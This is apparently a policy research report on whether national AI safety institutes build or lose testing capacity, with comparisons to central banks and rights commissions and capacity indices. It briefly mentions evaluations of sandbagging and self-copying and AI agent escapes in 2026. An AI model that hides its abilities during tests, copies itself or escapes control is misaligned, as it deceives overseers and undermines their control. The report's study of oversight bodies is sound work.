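The research gives some hope for institutes with weak beginnings. Across many countries, even commissions that governments founded for appearances tended to do some good, though any one of them could still fail. The five-year delay also suggests that an effect on safety would take longer to appear than the two-year limit for symbolic adoption, which concerns only whether an institute does its work. Even the British and American institutes will not have had five years until November 2028.

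### Why some agencies became real

The studies disagree about how far formal rules help. Linos and Pegram found that formal safeguards made human rights institutions much more effective, even in authoritarian states and countries in transition. Cukierman and colleagues found that central bank charters had no detectable relation to inflation in developing countries. Both results may be right. Inflation has many causes, so a real effect of the charter would be harder to detect. Governments also need money every year, so they may be more tempted to override a central bank than to silence a commission. Another difference is that human rights institutions in other countries regularly review whether a commission still meets the standard.

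This review is one example of an outside body attaching conditions to its support. A peer network of human rights institutions grades its members, and those with the top grade, "A", may speak in the United Nations Human Rights Council. The network has downgraded institutions in Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela. The threat of a downgrade gives a government a reason to keep its commission working, and requires little of the network. But graders can be lenient. The rights group Alkarama complained in 2016 that Qatar's committee had kept its "A" despite its lack of independence from the government.

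Lenders were already attaching conditions to money in the 1920s, when countries recovering from hyperinflation often obtained international loans only if their central banks had the authority to keep prices stable. Such conditions work best when they concern what the institution does. A lender that asks only for a new charter may get one without any change in the institution's work, which is the kind of imitation that Pritchett and colleagues describe in aid projects.

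Nobody attaches comparable conditions to an AI safety institute. The Network could, by reserving full membership for bodies that publish at least one test of a named model each year. This would make membership a better sign of capacity, but it would shut out countries such as Kenya. Two grades of membership would avoid that.

Linos and Pegram found that the power to handle complaints was particularly useful because it helped institutions build broad domestic support. People whose complaints a commission has taken up have a reason to object if the government cuts its staff. An AI safety institute has few such supporters, because most citizens never deal with one and those it has protected from an attack will not know it. Its most likely domestic allies are companies and public bodies that use its warnings, so publishing practical advice on cyberattacks may do more to protect the British institute's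 budget than another technical paper.

There is weaker evidence that skilled staff with a professional standing of their own can defend an organisation. Cukierman and colleagues list the quality of a central bank's research department among the things that affect the bank's real independence. They also argue that a governor who outlasts several governments and keeps prices stable can build a reputation that ministers hesitate to challenge. The Indonesian commission is a partial counterexample, because its generals had no obvious background in human rights and still did some of the work. AI evaluators have a small international profession, thanks partly to the joint tests, but their most attractive alternative employers are the companies they assess.

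Courts and markets can create more lasting demand. Stable prices help a country develop a capital market in which the government and companies can borrow cheaply, so a government that overrides its central bank may face higher interest rates. Several African human rights institutions, including Kenya's and Ghana's, have court-like powers, so people can bring cases to them and expect a decision. A regulator that issues licences faces similar demand, because a company cannot operate without its decision and will complain if none comes.

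Few people depend on an AI safety institute in this way. Outside the EU, a developer can usually release a model whatever the institute finds, and customers can buy it without seeing test results. Insurers or government buyers could create some demand by asking for an institute's results before they cover or buy a system, and they would then notice if the results stopped coming.

Complaints, licences and capital markets each give someone outside the agency something to lose if it stops working. Foreign money and a good statute do not always do this, which may be why they are less reliable. This is an inference, since none of the studies compares all these conditions. Causation may also run partly the other way, because a commission that already works well attracts more complaints, and investors trust a central bank that has already kept prices stable.

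### Where the comparison breaks down

There were scores or hundreds of the older agencies, so researchers could compare those that had a certain feature with those that did not. The main central bank estimate for developing countries used 135 observations, each covering one country in one decade. Only about a dozen AI safety institutes exist. Suppose that six had a statute and six did not, and that five of the six with a statute tested models, compared with two of the six without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in eight.

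Most countries in the Network are rich, but not all of them were in the industrial group, where law and practice were closer. Cukierman and colleagues placed South Korea, Singapore and Kenya in the developing group. Of these three, Kenya had the most stable central bank leadership, with a new governor about every six years, compared with every two to three years in Singapore and South Korea. Yet in the 1980s Kenya also had the highest inflation, at about 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent in Singapore. A country's history with one kind of agency is a poor basis for predicting how another will turn out.

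A central bank or a human rights commission can use much the same methods for decades, so a slow start does limited harm. But if an AI safety institute takes ten years to learn how to test today's models, those models will no longer be in use. Slow growth helps an institute only if its abilities improve faster than the tests become harder.

The most important difference is that most AI safety institutes depend on developers abroad, chiefly in the United States. Central banks deal with their own governments and banks, human rights institutions with their own countries' officials, and regulators mostly with companies that operate at home, so each government could strengthen its agency by changing its own laws or spending more. A Kenyan or Australian government could give its AI safety institute a statute, a generous budget and strong public support, and an American company could still refuse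 to share an unreleased model. Even Britain's well-funded institute ran into this problem in 2026.

The United States is the clearest exception because many leading developers are American companies. The EU can also use access to its market as leverage. For other governments, the older agencies are a better guide to testing open-weight and released models than to testing models before release, because a government can build capacity for the first kind of testing with its own people and money.

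## Whether institutes gain or lose capacity after their launch

A government can build up an AI safety institute with its own people and money, and it can also let one run down. An institute "fills in" if it adopts the label first and later gains the means to do testing and starts doing it. It "hollows out" if its capacity shrinks while the office stays open, usually under some version of its name.

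Determining whether an institute has gained or lost capacity requires at least two dated measurements of the same thing. The most useful measures are annual spending, the number of technical staff on a fixed day each year, and the number of named models the institute has tested. Comparing figures that were counted differently can suggest growth that did not happen, as may be the case with the two estimates of the American centre's staff.

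An institute with a flat budget can also lose capacity, because testing a current model takes more and more resources. The American centre has had $10 million a year since 2024–25. If, for illustration, the cost of a thorough evaluation rose by 30 per cent a year, the same grant would buy about 59 per cent as much testing two years later.

### Britain

The British institute has the longest series of figures, and they have risen. It began as a taskforce in April 2023 and became the AI Safety Institute that November. It had tested five models by June 2024 and more than 30 by October 2025. If both totals count tests in the same way, the pace rose from about 0.7 models a month between November 2023 and June 2024 to at least 1.6 a month over the next 16 months.

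The staff figures are less complete. A hey.paris post from late 2025 or soon after gives an undated figure of over 30 technical staff. The Japanese government counted about 90 specialists at the institute in September 2025, so the blog was probably repeating an early figure. DSIT reported over 100 in July 2026. On these figures, the technical team roughly tripled, but most of the growth came before autumn 2025.

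The work has also become more varied. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, lists a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself and experiments in detecting sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. He also lists a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. A director's review of his own year will leave out the failures, but outsiders can read the *Science* article and judge it.

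Britain has had turnover at the top as well. In December 2025 Beaumont had been in the top job for only a few months, and by the autumn of 2026 Henry de Zoete had replaced him. Frequent changes of governor were a warning sign at central banks in developing countries, but AISI kept testing models through its changes of leadership. It published cyber results for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026 and its findings on GPT-6 Astra in September.

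### The United States

The American centre changed heads twice between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted only days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked at Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, an energy official from the first Trump administration, left after three months, on 20 July according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

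The administration gave no reason for Fall's exit, but an official cited in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) said the post was interim from the start. If so, his exit matters less than the failure to replace him. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

Congress rejected the large cut to NIST that the administration had proposed for the 2026 fiscal year, and the centre kept its grant, so money was not its main problem. But the members of Congress who protected the budget could not choose the centre's director or decide what it published.

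In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the president's new order on reviewing models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* also reports that the White House had the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Evaluations continued inside the government.

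On 23 July, after the instruction, the centre and its British counterpart still released a joint report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Officials may have exempted Chinese models or approved this report separately, but neither explanation is on record. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November ABC News described the centre as no longer publishing its research.

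The choice of models had narrowed long before that. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* appeared in autumn 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes a test from that November. The centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and then GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. All of these are open-weight models from Chinese companies. The last American models on record as the main subject of a published test are the two that the centre examined with the British in late 2024. This pattern suits a government that wants to draw attention to foreign rivals' faults, but it also has a more innocent explanation, since the centre needs no developer's permission to test an open model or publish the results.

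The July report suggests that the centre still had capable evaluators. The two institutes measured how often Kimi K3 could build a working attack from a known software flaw and gave confidence intervals for the results. NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It is unclear how much of this work was British.

Other parts of the government were meanwhile taking over decisions about AI. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. CNA reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, in about April to help manage the centre. The three senior officials the administration planned to move would report to Cairncross and Kratsios.

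Some people quoted by ABC News fear that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expect that being close to the president will bring it prominence and perhaps money. The second view is plausible, since Britain also moved its institute towards the centre of government in 2026. But Britain moved the whole institute, which published the Astra findings two months later, whereas the American plan moves three leaders and leaves their colleagues at NIST.

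Outsiders cannot see enough to tell whether the centre has lost capacity. Its grant and its task of evaluating models are unchanged. Staff have left, but nobody has published how many. The public record shows none of its own tests since July 2026, so it may be testing in secret or not testing at all. It has clearly lost a permanent head, some of its independence and its public voice. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office is a clearer case of lost capacity. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that the office lost some 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget before its public reports disappeared from its website.

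### Japan and the newer institutes

Japan launched its AI safety institute in February 2024 and gave it large sums almost two years later, but its staff had barely grown by March 2026. To reach the government's target of 60 by March 2027, the institute would have to double its staff in a year. This report has no figure for hiring since March 2026 and no record of any test paid for with the new money.

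Canada pledged C$50 million over five years for its institute in 2024, so it has passed the two-year limit for judging an adoption. If it spread the money evenly, it would have spent about C$20 million by March 2026. Figures for its staff and actual spending are still missing, so calling the adoption symbolic would be a guess.

The Australian government announced its institute on 25 November 2025 and planned to open it early in 2026. The institute's yearly funding should rise about two and a half times after the first financial year, which would let it grow if the money arrives on schedule. In its first year, the public record shows job advertisements and a budget, but no test by the institute itself. hey.paris proposes judging it after two years by whether it has tested models, published findings and built tools that others use. Requiring that others use its tools is stricter than the definition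 of substantive adoption.

India's institute has existed on paper since January 2025. Neither its own budget nor its headcount is on record, so its initial capacity and any change since then are unknown.

| Body | Earlier reading | Latest reading | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Five models tested (June 2024) | Over 30 tested (October 2025); over 100 technical staff (July 2026) | Filling in |
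| United States | $10 million a year; published tests of unreleased models (2024) | $10 million a year; no published test since July (November 2026) | Loss of public output; effect on capacity unclear |
| European Union | No head for the AI safety unit (2024) | Cyber tests of open models (July 2025); legal powers in force (August 2026) | Filling in, though no formal evaluation yet |
| Japan | About 23 staff (older reports) | About 30 staff and a large one-off grant (March–April 2026) | Money growing; little change in staff |
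| France | Contributed a test and marked answers (February 2025) | Ran variations of a test (July 2025) | Some growth |
| South Korea | Translated and marked answers (February 2025) | Ran variations of a test (July 2025); statute in force (January 2026) | Some growth |
| Singapore | Red-teamed a frontier model (2024) | Led two joint exercises (2025) | Growth in joint work; means missing |
| Kenya | Marked answers (February 2025) | Wrote test tasks (July 2025) | Slight growth with borrowed capacity |
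| Canada | Translated and marked answers (February 2025) | The same (July 2025); guidance paper (July 2026) | No clear change |
| Australia | Joint tests by existing researchers, before the institute existed (2025) | Institute announced; A$3.5 million for 2025–26 | Too new |
| India | Announced (January 2025) | No figure for the institute itself (August 2026) | Missing |
| Germany | Decision to found (June 2026) | Opened (August 2026) | Too new |

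The table probably overstates the institutes' net gain in capacity, because governments announce new funding and hires but rarely announce that an evaluator has resigned or a project has stopped.

### What pushes an institute up or down

Shocks seem to raise demand for testing, but they do not always help the institute, because ministers decide who does the testing. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed several governments in the spring of 2026. Germany founded an institute within months and gave the model as a reason. Britain used its institute's test to warn companies and later promised the institute another £120 million, although the escapes of AI agents that summer and the dispute over access may have contributed as much to that decision. In Washington, the model strengthened security officials who wanted more control over evaluation, and some in the administration complained that the president's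 order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

A founding team's prestige can also either increase or reduce an institute's capacity. Experienced evaluators attract others, and Beaumont credits the British institute's achievements partly to staff who had worked at the frontier of AI. Burns had that kind of background and lost his job because of it. An institute that recruits from the developers it tests needs a government that tolerates those ties.

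A change of government may not be enough to explain why an institute loses capacity. hey.paris argues that the American institute collapsed because it depended on the executive, and advises Australia to establish its own in legislation. But the British institute also rests on an executive decision, and its budget grew through a change of governing party in 2024 and a change of prime minister in 2026. The Pentagon's testing office had a legal duty to publish its reports and withdrew them anyway.

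Dependence on one patron is harder to measure and may be more important. The British institute depends on the prime minister. The American centre answered to a commerce secretary who shared control of it with rivals. OpenAI supported the centre and asked the government to give it more resources and responsibilities. The company may value the centre's expertise, but it also has reason to prefer a familiar civilian tester to security agencies that might delay its launches. An institute that owes its survival to a company it examines has a conflict of interest, even if nobody asks it for a favour.

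Federal purchasing officials may become a different kind of supporter of the centre. NIST lists an agreement under which the centre would help the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, evaluate AI before buying it.

### The label as a seed

Some institutes began with little more than a name and a small budget. One argument for this approach is that a government can create an institute at low cost while few voters care about the issue, then expand it when it needs more capacity. The argument depends on four premises, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

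Governments can adopt the label of an AI safety institute and put off the full choice about capacity only because the label is cheap. Several institutes cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, and joining the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without an institute costs less.

The case for starting with a small institute also assumes that it makes later growth faster. Such an institute may already have a legal home, a hiring procedure, contacts at developers and some experience of joint tests. Japan supports this assumption, because its government could add money and posts to a body that had existed for almost two years. Germany is a counterexample, because it had no earlier institute but went from a cabinet decision to an opening in under three months by using two agencies that already had relevant experts. Setting up a small institute early may therefore help countries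 without a strong cybersecurity agency much more than countries that have one.

For a small institute to grow, demand for capacity has to arrive before the government abandons the institute. This seemed more plausible after the events of 2026 than at the end of 2024, because within three years of the first institutes' launch, governments had seen models that could carry out serious cyberattacks.

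Finally, the government has to give the new money and work to the institute it already has. Britain and Japan did so, but the United States gave much of the work to others, which is the clearest failure of the seed argument so far. An established body can have rivals, and a crisis gives them a chance to win the new money and work.

The main objection is that having an institute in name reduces the pressure to build real capacity, because a minister can point to it when asked what the government is doing about dangerous AI. Whether this outweighs the time an institute saves once a government decides to build depends on the size of each effect. For example, a government without an institute might have a 15 per cent chance each year of deciding to build real capacity, and then need three years to do it. A government with a small institute might have a 10 per cent chance each year because it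 feels less pressure, but then need only one year.

| Years from now | Chance of working capacity without the label | Chance with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 34% |
| 6 | 39% | 41% |
| 7 | 48% | 47% |
| 10 | 68% | 61% |

With these invented numbers, the label helps for six years and then does slight harm. The seed argument should appeal more to someone who expects the greatest dangers soon than to someone planning for the 2040s. If the label did not reduce the pressure, the government with an institute would stay ahead throughout.

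Launching an institute may even increase the pressure on a government to do more. In Australia, David Pocock could ask why the institute's budget was so far below Britain's only because there was a budget to compare. Japan's prime minister used the size of the British institute's staff as a target for Japan's. Because the American centre had been publishing reports, members of Congress noticed when they stopped. But the Australian minister answered Pocock by promising later improvement, which fits the objection that an institute helps a government put off further action. These anecdotes cannot show what the governments would have done without an institute.

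### What three years of data can decide

Only the British and American institutes have existed for three years. Britain's taskforce grew into an institute with real capacity, which shows that a small institute can expand. Within two years, the American centre went from joint tests of unreleased models to publishing nothing, so an early start does not secure an institute's future.

A sample of twelve institutes would be too small to show precisely how often institutes gain capacity after launch. If three of the twelve had done so, and the twelve were a random sample of all the institutes that governments might found, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 5 to 57 per cent. The actual uncertainty would be greater, because institutes copy one another and react to the same events, so they are not independent cases.

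Counting a young institute as a failure because it has not grown after 18 months would make filling in look rarer than it is, since the institute may still grow. Researchers who study the timing of events call such a case censored. They take it as evidence that growth in that country takes longer than 18 months, if it happens at all. Hollowing out is hard to estimate because only an institute that once had capacity can lose it, and so far few have had much.

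Separating the effect of the label from the effects of wealth or talent would require data on comparable countries that never adopted it, including figures for their security agencies and laboratories. The Network's members are a poor sample because they are mostly rich and chose to join. Governments adopted the label at different times, so researchers may later be able to compare early and late adopters if each institute publishes its technical headcount, spending and a list of tested models on the same date every year. Britain comes closest to doing so. Australia's institute will pass the two-year limit in November 2027, and Japan's deadline for employing 100 people is March 2029.

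## Counting institutes by capacity instead of by name

A count by capacity includes an institute only if it has something besides the name. Counting by name gives twelve institutes, including the German and Indian ones, which are outside the Network, and many comparisons stop at this count. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), for example, lists the Canadian, British and American institutes all as "exists". Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has the same problem with national AI strategies, and warns readers to treat its count as evidence of "policy intent rather than actual progress".

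### A ladder of six rungs

The table uses the evidence from the earlier sections, which dates from between 2024 and December 2026.

| Rung | Yes | No | Missing | Bodies with a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the label | 12 | 0 | 0 | All |
| Has its own published money | 7 | 0 | 5 | Australia, Canada, EU, Japan, Singapore, UK, US |
| Has published technical staff | 1 | 1 | 10 | UK |
| Has computing power for its own tests | 1 | 1 | 10 | UK |
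| Has legal power over companies | 1 | 10 | 1 | EU |
| Has tested a named model before release | 2 | 1 | 9 | UK, US |

A body gets a yes for funding if there is a published sum for it by name. The EU's set-up funding and Japan's one-off grant therefore count, although neither comes with a yearly figure. The United States' yes for pre-release testing dates from 2024.

The count falls from twelve to two partly because some bodies lack capacity and partly because information about them is unpublished. With five rungs below the label for each of twelve bodies, there are 60 answers to find, and 35 are missing. Anywhere from one to eleven bodies could have technical staff, since only Japan's is known to have none. Eleven is hard to believe given the known budgets, but the evidence does not rule it out. Legal power is the only rung below the label where the count is nearly certain, because laws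 are public. One body has it, or two if Kenya's institute has powers that nobody has reported.

The number of bodies that reach the computing rung also depends on how strict the test is. If running any model is enough, eight pass instead of one. Six of the additional bodies qualify through the joint exercises, though Australia and Japan are doubtful cases, and the American centre qualifies through its tests of open-weight models.

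A body can hold a higher rung without holding every rung below it. The EU AI Office has legal power but has not published a technical headcount, while the British institute has the headcount but no legal power. If each rung required all the lower ones, Britain would stop at computing power and no body would reach the top two rungs. If the legal rung were removed, Britain would be the only one to reach the top.

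### The effective number of institutes

The ladder treats a budget of $80 million and one of $5 million as the same yes. The effective number of institutes corrects for this by measuring how concentrated the capacity is. Political scientists use the formula to count parties in a parliament, where one large party and several tiny ones make something close to a one-party system:

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

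Here p is each institute's share of the total funding. Two institutes with equal funding count as 2. If one has three-quarters of the funding and the other a quarter, they count as 1 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 1.6.

The table gives yearly budgets in dollars for the five bodies whose budgets can be converted. Britain's figure is the annual average of its £240 million settlement.

| Body | Yearly budget (US$ million) | Share | Share squared |
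|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 80 | 0.726 | 0.527 |
| United States | 10 | 0.091 | 0.008 |
| Singapore | 7.8 | 0.071 | 0.005 |
| Canada | 7.2 | 0.065 | 0.004 |
| Australia | 5.2 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Total | 110.2 | 1 | 0.547 |

One divided by 0.547 is about 1.8, so the five institutes are as concentrated as 1.8 equal ones would be. Almost all of the 0.547 comes from Britain's share.

Other reasonable inputs give other answers.

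| Input | Bodies | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets as above | 5 | 1.8 |
| Britain at the £66 million on its website, without Australia | 4 | 1.6 |
| Britain's extra £120 million spread over three years | 5 | 1.5 |
| Britain's extra £120 million all in one year | 5 | 1.3 |
| Japan's ¥8.8 billion grant added, all in one year | 6 | 2.8 |
| Total staff (UK 200, EU 125, US 60, Japan 30) | 4 | 2.9 |
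| Total staff, with only a sixth of the EU AI Office | 4 | 2.2 |

The staff figures look less concentrated than the budgets, but the two lists have only Britain and the United States in common. For these two alone, the effective number of institutes is 1.2 by budget and 1.6 by total staff. By technical staff it is exactly 1, but only because a single institute has published a figure.

The formula measures concentration, not how much testing the world can do. Britain's extra money lowers the effective number from 1.8 to 1.5, although more testing is presumably better. If Britain instead cut its institute to $10 million a year, the effective number would rise to about 4.8 while the total budget fell by nearly two-thirds. The effective number is therefore meaningful only alongside the total budget, here about $110 million a year.

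### Missing figures

Leaving a body out of the formula has the same effect as giving it a budget of zero, since zero adds nothing to the total or the sum of squares. The figure of 1.8 is therefore calculated as if seven of the twelve bodies had no budget. Statisticians call it imputation when they fill such gaps with estimates, and the simplest method is to use the average of the known values. Giving each of the seven the median budget, $7.8 million, raises the effective number to 3.8, and giving each the mean, $22 million, raises it to 7.0. The mean is a poor guess because Britain's budget alone pulls it far above what the other four spend, but the two calculations show how much the effective number depends on the estimate used.

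The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the standard guide to building such scores, distinguishes values that are missing by chance from values that are missing because of how large or small they are. The usual example of the second kind is wealthy people declining to state their income. Most imputation methods work only if a value's size does not affect whether it is missing, and no statistical test can confirm this. Institute budgets probably fail this condition, because a government that funds its institute generously has more reason to publish the figure.

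Missing answers can also change which body ranks first. The next table scores each body on the five rungs below the label, first counting a missing answer as a no and then leaving it out.

| Body | Yes | No | Missing | Score, missing counted as no | Score, missing left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| European Union | 2 | 0 | 3 | 40% | 100% |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 2 | 40% | 67% |
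| Australia, Canada, Singapore (each) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20% | 50% |
| Japan | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| France, Germany, India, South Korea (each) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% | No score |

Both methods are defensible, but they produce different leaders. Britain ranks first if missing answers count against a body, while the EU AI Office ranks first if they are left out, because none of its recorded answers is a definite no. Leaving out missing answers also puts countries that are open about their weaknesses at a disadvantage. Japan falls below Canada only because Japan's Cabinet Office published a frank assessment of its institute's weaknesses, while Canada has published almost nothing about its own.

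Scoring institutes' computing power from regional counts of supercomputers may be no safer than guessing. Stanford HAI counted 44 state-backed AI supercomputing clusters in Europe and Central Asia in 2025 and two in South Asia. Scores based on these counts would favour France and hurt India, but no published document grants the French or Indian institute time on any of these machines. The OECD accepts substitute measures where data are scarce, but recommends checking them against the real measure wherever the data allow, and no such data exist for institutes' computing power.

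### Adding, multiplying and weighting

Each body's scores on the separate dimensions then have to be combined. Adding them lets a strength in one dimension make up for a weakness in another. Multiplying them prevents this when any score is zero, because the product is then zero too.

In April 2026, Japan had a one-off grant of about $59 million, equal to 74 per cent of Britain's yearly budget, so it scores 0.74 for money. It scores 0 for evaluators because, according to the Cabinet Office, it lacked the people to run evaluations. Averaging the two scores ranks Japan above a hypothetical institute with a quarter of Britain's money and a quarter of its evaluators, by 0.37 to 0.25, while multiplying them ranks Japan below it, by 0 to 0.06.

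Multiplying fits the definition of substantive adoption better, since that definition requires all four means at once. But one mistaken zero reduces a body's whole score to zero. Including legal power over companies as a factor would also give every institute in the world a zero, because none has a yes on all five rungs. Legal power is not one of the four means, so it belongs in a separate column.

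The ranking also depends on how the rungs are weighted. The American centre and the EU AI Office each have two yeses. If legal power counts double, the EU moves ahead, and if testing before release counts double, the United States does. The first weighting suits a reader who wants to know which body could force a company to withdraw a model, and the second suits one who wants to know which has examined an unreleased model. Britain's lead depends less on the weights. With missing answers counted as no, the EU overtakes Britain only if legal power weighs more than three times as much as each of the other rungs.

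Some rankings are less sensitive to the choice of weights. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reproduces the OECD's 2024 scores for national AI policy, in which the United States scores higher than France on research and development (0.73 to 0.37), infrastructure (0.72 to 0.61) and policy environment (0.87 to 0.71). They tie on jobs and skills, and France leads on international co-operation by 0.60 to 0.59. France would rank first of the two only if co-operation had more than eleven times the weight of infrastructure, even if research and policy counted for nothing. The maker of an index can do this check in a few minutes to show readers which positions depend on the weights chosen.

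Equal weights are not neutral either, because money pays for staff and computing power, so weighting all three equally counts much of the budget more than once. Statistical techniques can find such overlaps, but the OECD advises against using them when there are few countries relative to the number of indicators. With more than half the entries missing, twelve institutes are far too few for five dimensions.

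### Size, population and logarithms

The OECD recommends dividing figures by population, income or a similar measure to compare large and small countries fairly. Dividing the five known institute budgets this way reorders the whole list. The table uses rounded population and GDP figures for 2025.

| Body | Yearly budget (US$ million) | Budget per resident (US$) | Budget per $1 million of GDP (US$) |
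|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 80 | 1.16 | 20 |
| United States | 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Singapore | 7.8 | 1.28 | 14 |
| Canada | 7.2 | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| Australia | 5.2 | 0.19 | 2.9 |

The United States ranks second by total budget but last by budget per resident and by budget relative to GDP. Singapore ranks first per resident, but its budget figure is unconfirmed, and its lead disappears if Britain's budget is £66 million instead of £60 million. Canada and Australia swap places between the per-resident and GDP rankings.

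Testing a model costs about the same in a country of six million people as in one of 340 million, so the total budget is the better guide to whether an institute can do the work. The budget as a share of GDP shows how much effort a government makes relative to what it could afford, and by that measure the American figure is remarkably low. An index of capacity should use totals and an index of political commitment should use shares of GDP, because a single score combining the two would not measure either one clearly.

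The usual way to put budgets on a scale from 0 to 1 is to subtract the lowest value and divide by the range. Britain then scores 1, Australia 0 and the United States 0.06, so the countries other than Britain look almost identical. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, the American score rises to 0.24 and Singapore's from 0.03 to 0.15. Logarithms suit cases where the first units matter most. In one technology index that the OECD discusses, the United Nations used them for telephones and electricity, because an extra telephone matters more to a country that has few.

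A logarithmic scale suits institutes up to a point, because going from no evaluators to ten matters more than going from 100 to 110. But it also gives credit for amounts too small to do anything with, and because the logarithm of zero is undefined, an institute without a budget has to be assigned an arbitrary small number. It may be better to divide each institute's budget by the cost of properly testing one current frontier model, with a maximum score of 1. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of that cost.

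### Credit for borrowed capacity

In the joint exercise of July 2025, two members led the tests, six ran models and nine took part in some way. The number of institutes that "did agent testing" that summer could therefore be two, six or nine, depending on the definition.

An index of capacity also has to decide who gets credit for shared tools such as Inspect, Britain's free evaluation software. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the British institute "adequate" on sharing work between levels of government, partly because Inspect spreads evaluation capacity to other jurisdictions. An index could also credit every institute that uses Inspect, but giving full credit to both the British institute and the users would count the same software many times and overstate the world's testing capacity.

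A count should credit only the lender if it measures what a country could do if others withdrew their help, and should credit the borrower if it measures what the country's ministers can find out today. Kenya's staff wrote fraud tests that Singapore ran, so they would get no credit for the tests on the first measure and some on the second. One solution is to record what a body has done with its own means and with borrowed means in separate columns, and add them only when the question calls for it.

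### Existing scores and the case for a single number

The closest existing score is in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates how ready 24 countries were to govern advanced AI on 31 August 2026. Its writing group came mainly from Chinese institutions, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The report uses 22 indicators and places each country in one of five tiers (S, A, B, C or D) according to fixed conditions. On the indicator for regulators and coordination between agencies, a country with a national AI safety institute and nothing else gets a C. To reach a B, it also needs some published output and either a coordinating body or a regulator.

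The number of countries falls from one measure to the next, much as it does on the ladder. Sixteen of the 24 countries reached one of the top two tiers for setting standards, eleven for safety research, seven for funding and organising their governance of AI, and five for controlling how companies deploy risky systems. The scheme rates countries, not institutes. Its evidence for red-teaming includes companies' own reports, so a country with active developers can score well even if its institute tests nothing. A "No" in the data means that the researchers found no evidence. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that an arrangement may exist without leaving evidence, but a "No" still lowers a country's tier.

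The World Internet Conference published no overall score or ranking, but research on state capacity offers a reason to combine indicators. *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (Hanson and Sigman, 2021) combines 21 indicators of state capacity, such as tax revenue, police numbers and census frequency, for up to 163 countries a year between 1960 and 2015. It distinguishes a state's capacity to raise revenue, to keep order and to administer. Its statistical model treats each indicator as an imperfect measure of something that cannot be observed directly. The model gave consistent results when it estimated a single capacity, but not when it estimated two or three separate ones. States that tax well also tend to police and administer well, so a single score loses little information.

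AI safety institutes don't yet fit that pattern. The EU has the legal power and Britain has the money, while Japan recently had far more money than evaluators. A single number would hide these differences. The method also needs a lot of data. Hanson and Sigman had at least six indicators for a country in a given year in 99 per cent of cases, with a median of twelve. Their model tolerates gaps because it can draw on decades of other figures, whereas France's institute has only one known answer on the ladder.

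Hanson and Sigman separated a state's abilities from its decisions about using them, because judging capacity by results can mistake a choice for an inability. The American centre, for example, may have stopped publishing tests by choice. An index of institutes' capacity should do the same, leaving testing out of the score and showing it in the next column. An institute with the means to test but no tests would then be shown as having unused capacity instead of getting a middling score.

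The OECD describes a long-running disagreement between people who want a single figure because it attracts attention and people who would publish only a good set of indicators because they find the weights used to combine them arbitrary. Attention is valuable for institutes, as Japan's British-inspired target of 200 staff shows, but a ministry could meet that target without hiring any evaluators. If governments are going to aim for a single figure, the number of evaluators employed on a fixed day each year would be harder to meet without building real capacity, and it needs no weights.

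## What a count of institutes shows about state capability

Governments rarely publish how many evaluators they employ, so anyone who wants to know how many states could examine a dangerous new model usually starts from the number of states with an institute. Researchers call this a diffusion count, the number of countries that have adopted a policy or institution by a given date. People often move from a high count to a claim about ability without spelling out the steps, which are roughly these:

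1. Many states have adopted AI safety institutes.
2. States adopt institutions that they mean to use.
3. A state that adopts an institution acquires the ability that goes with it.
4. So many states can now test advanced AI.

The claim about intentions supports the claim about ability, because a government that intends to use its institute has a reason to pay for staff and computers. But the argument seems to work only if the meaning of "adopt" changes partway through. Many states have adopted institutes in the sense of taking the label, but they may still be unable to test anything. If adopting means setting up a body that can do the work, ability follows almost by definition, but nobody has shown that many states have done this.

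### Testing the premises

Eleven countries have an AI safety institute of their own, fewer than 6 per cent of the United Nations' 193 member states. The total rises to 36 if it includes all 27 countries for which the EU AI Office acts. The bodies are also less alike than their shared name suggests. The founding mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) came from institutes and "government mandated offices", a phrase that could cover very different bodies.

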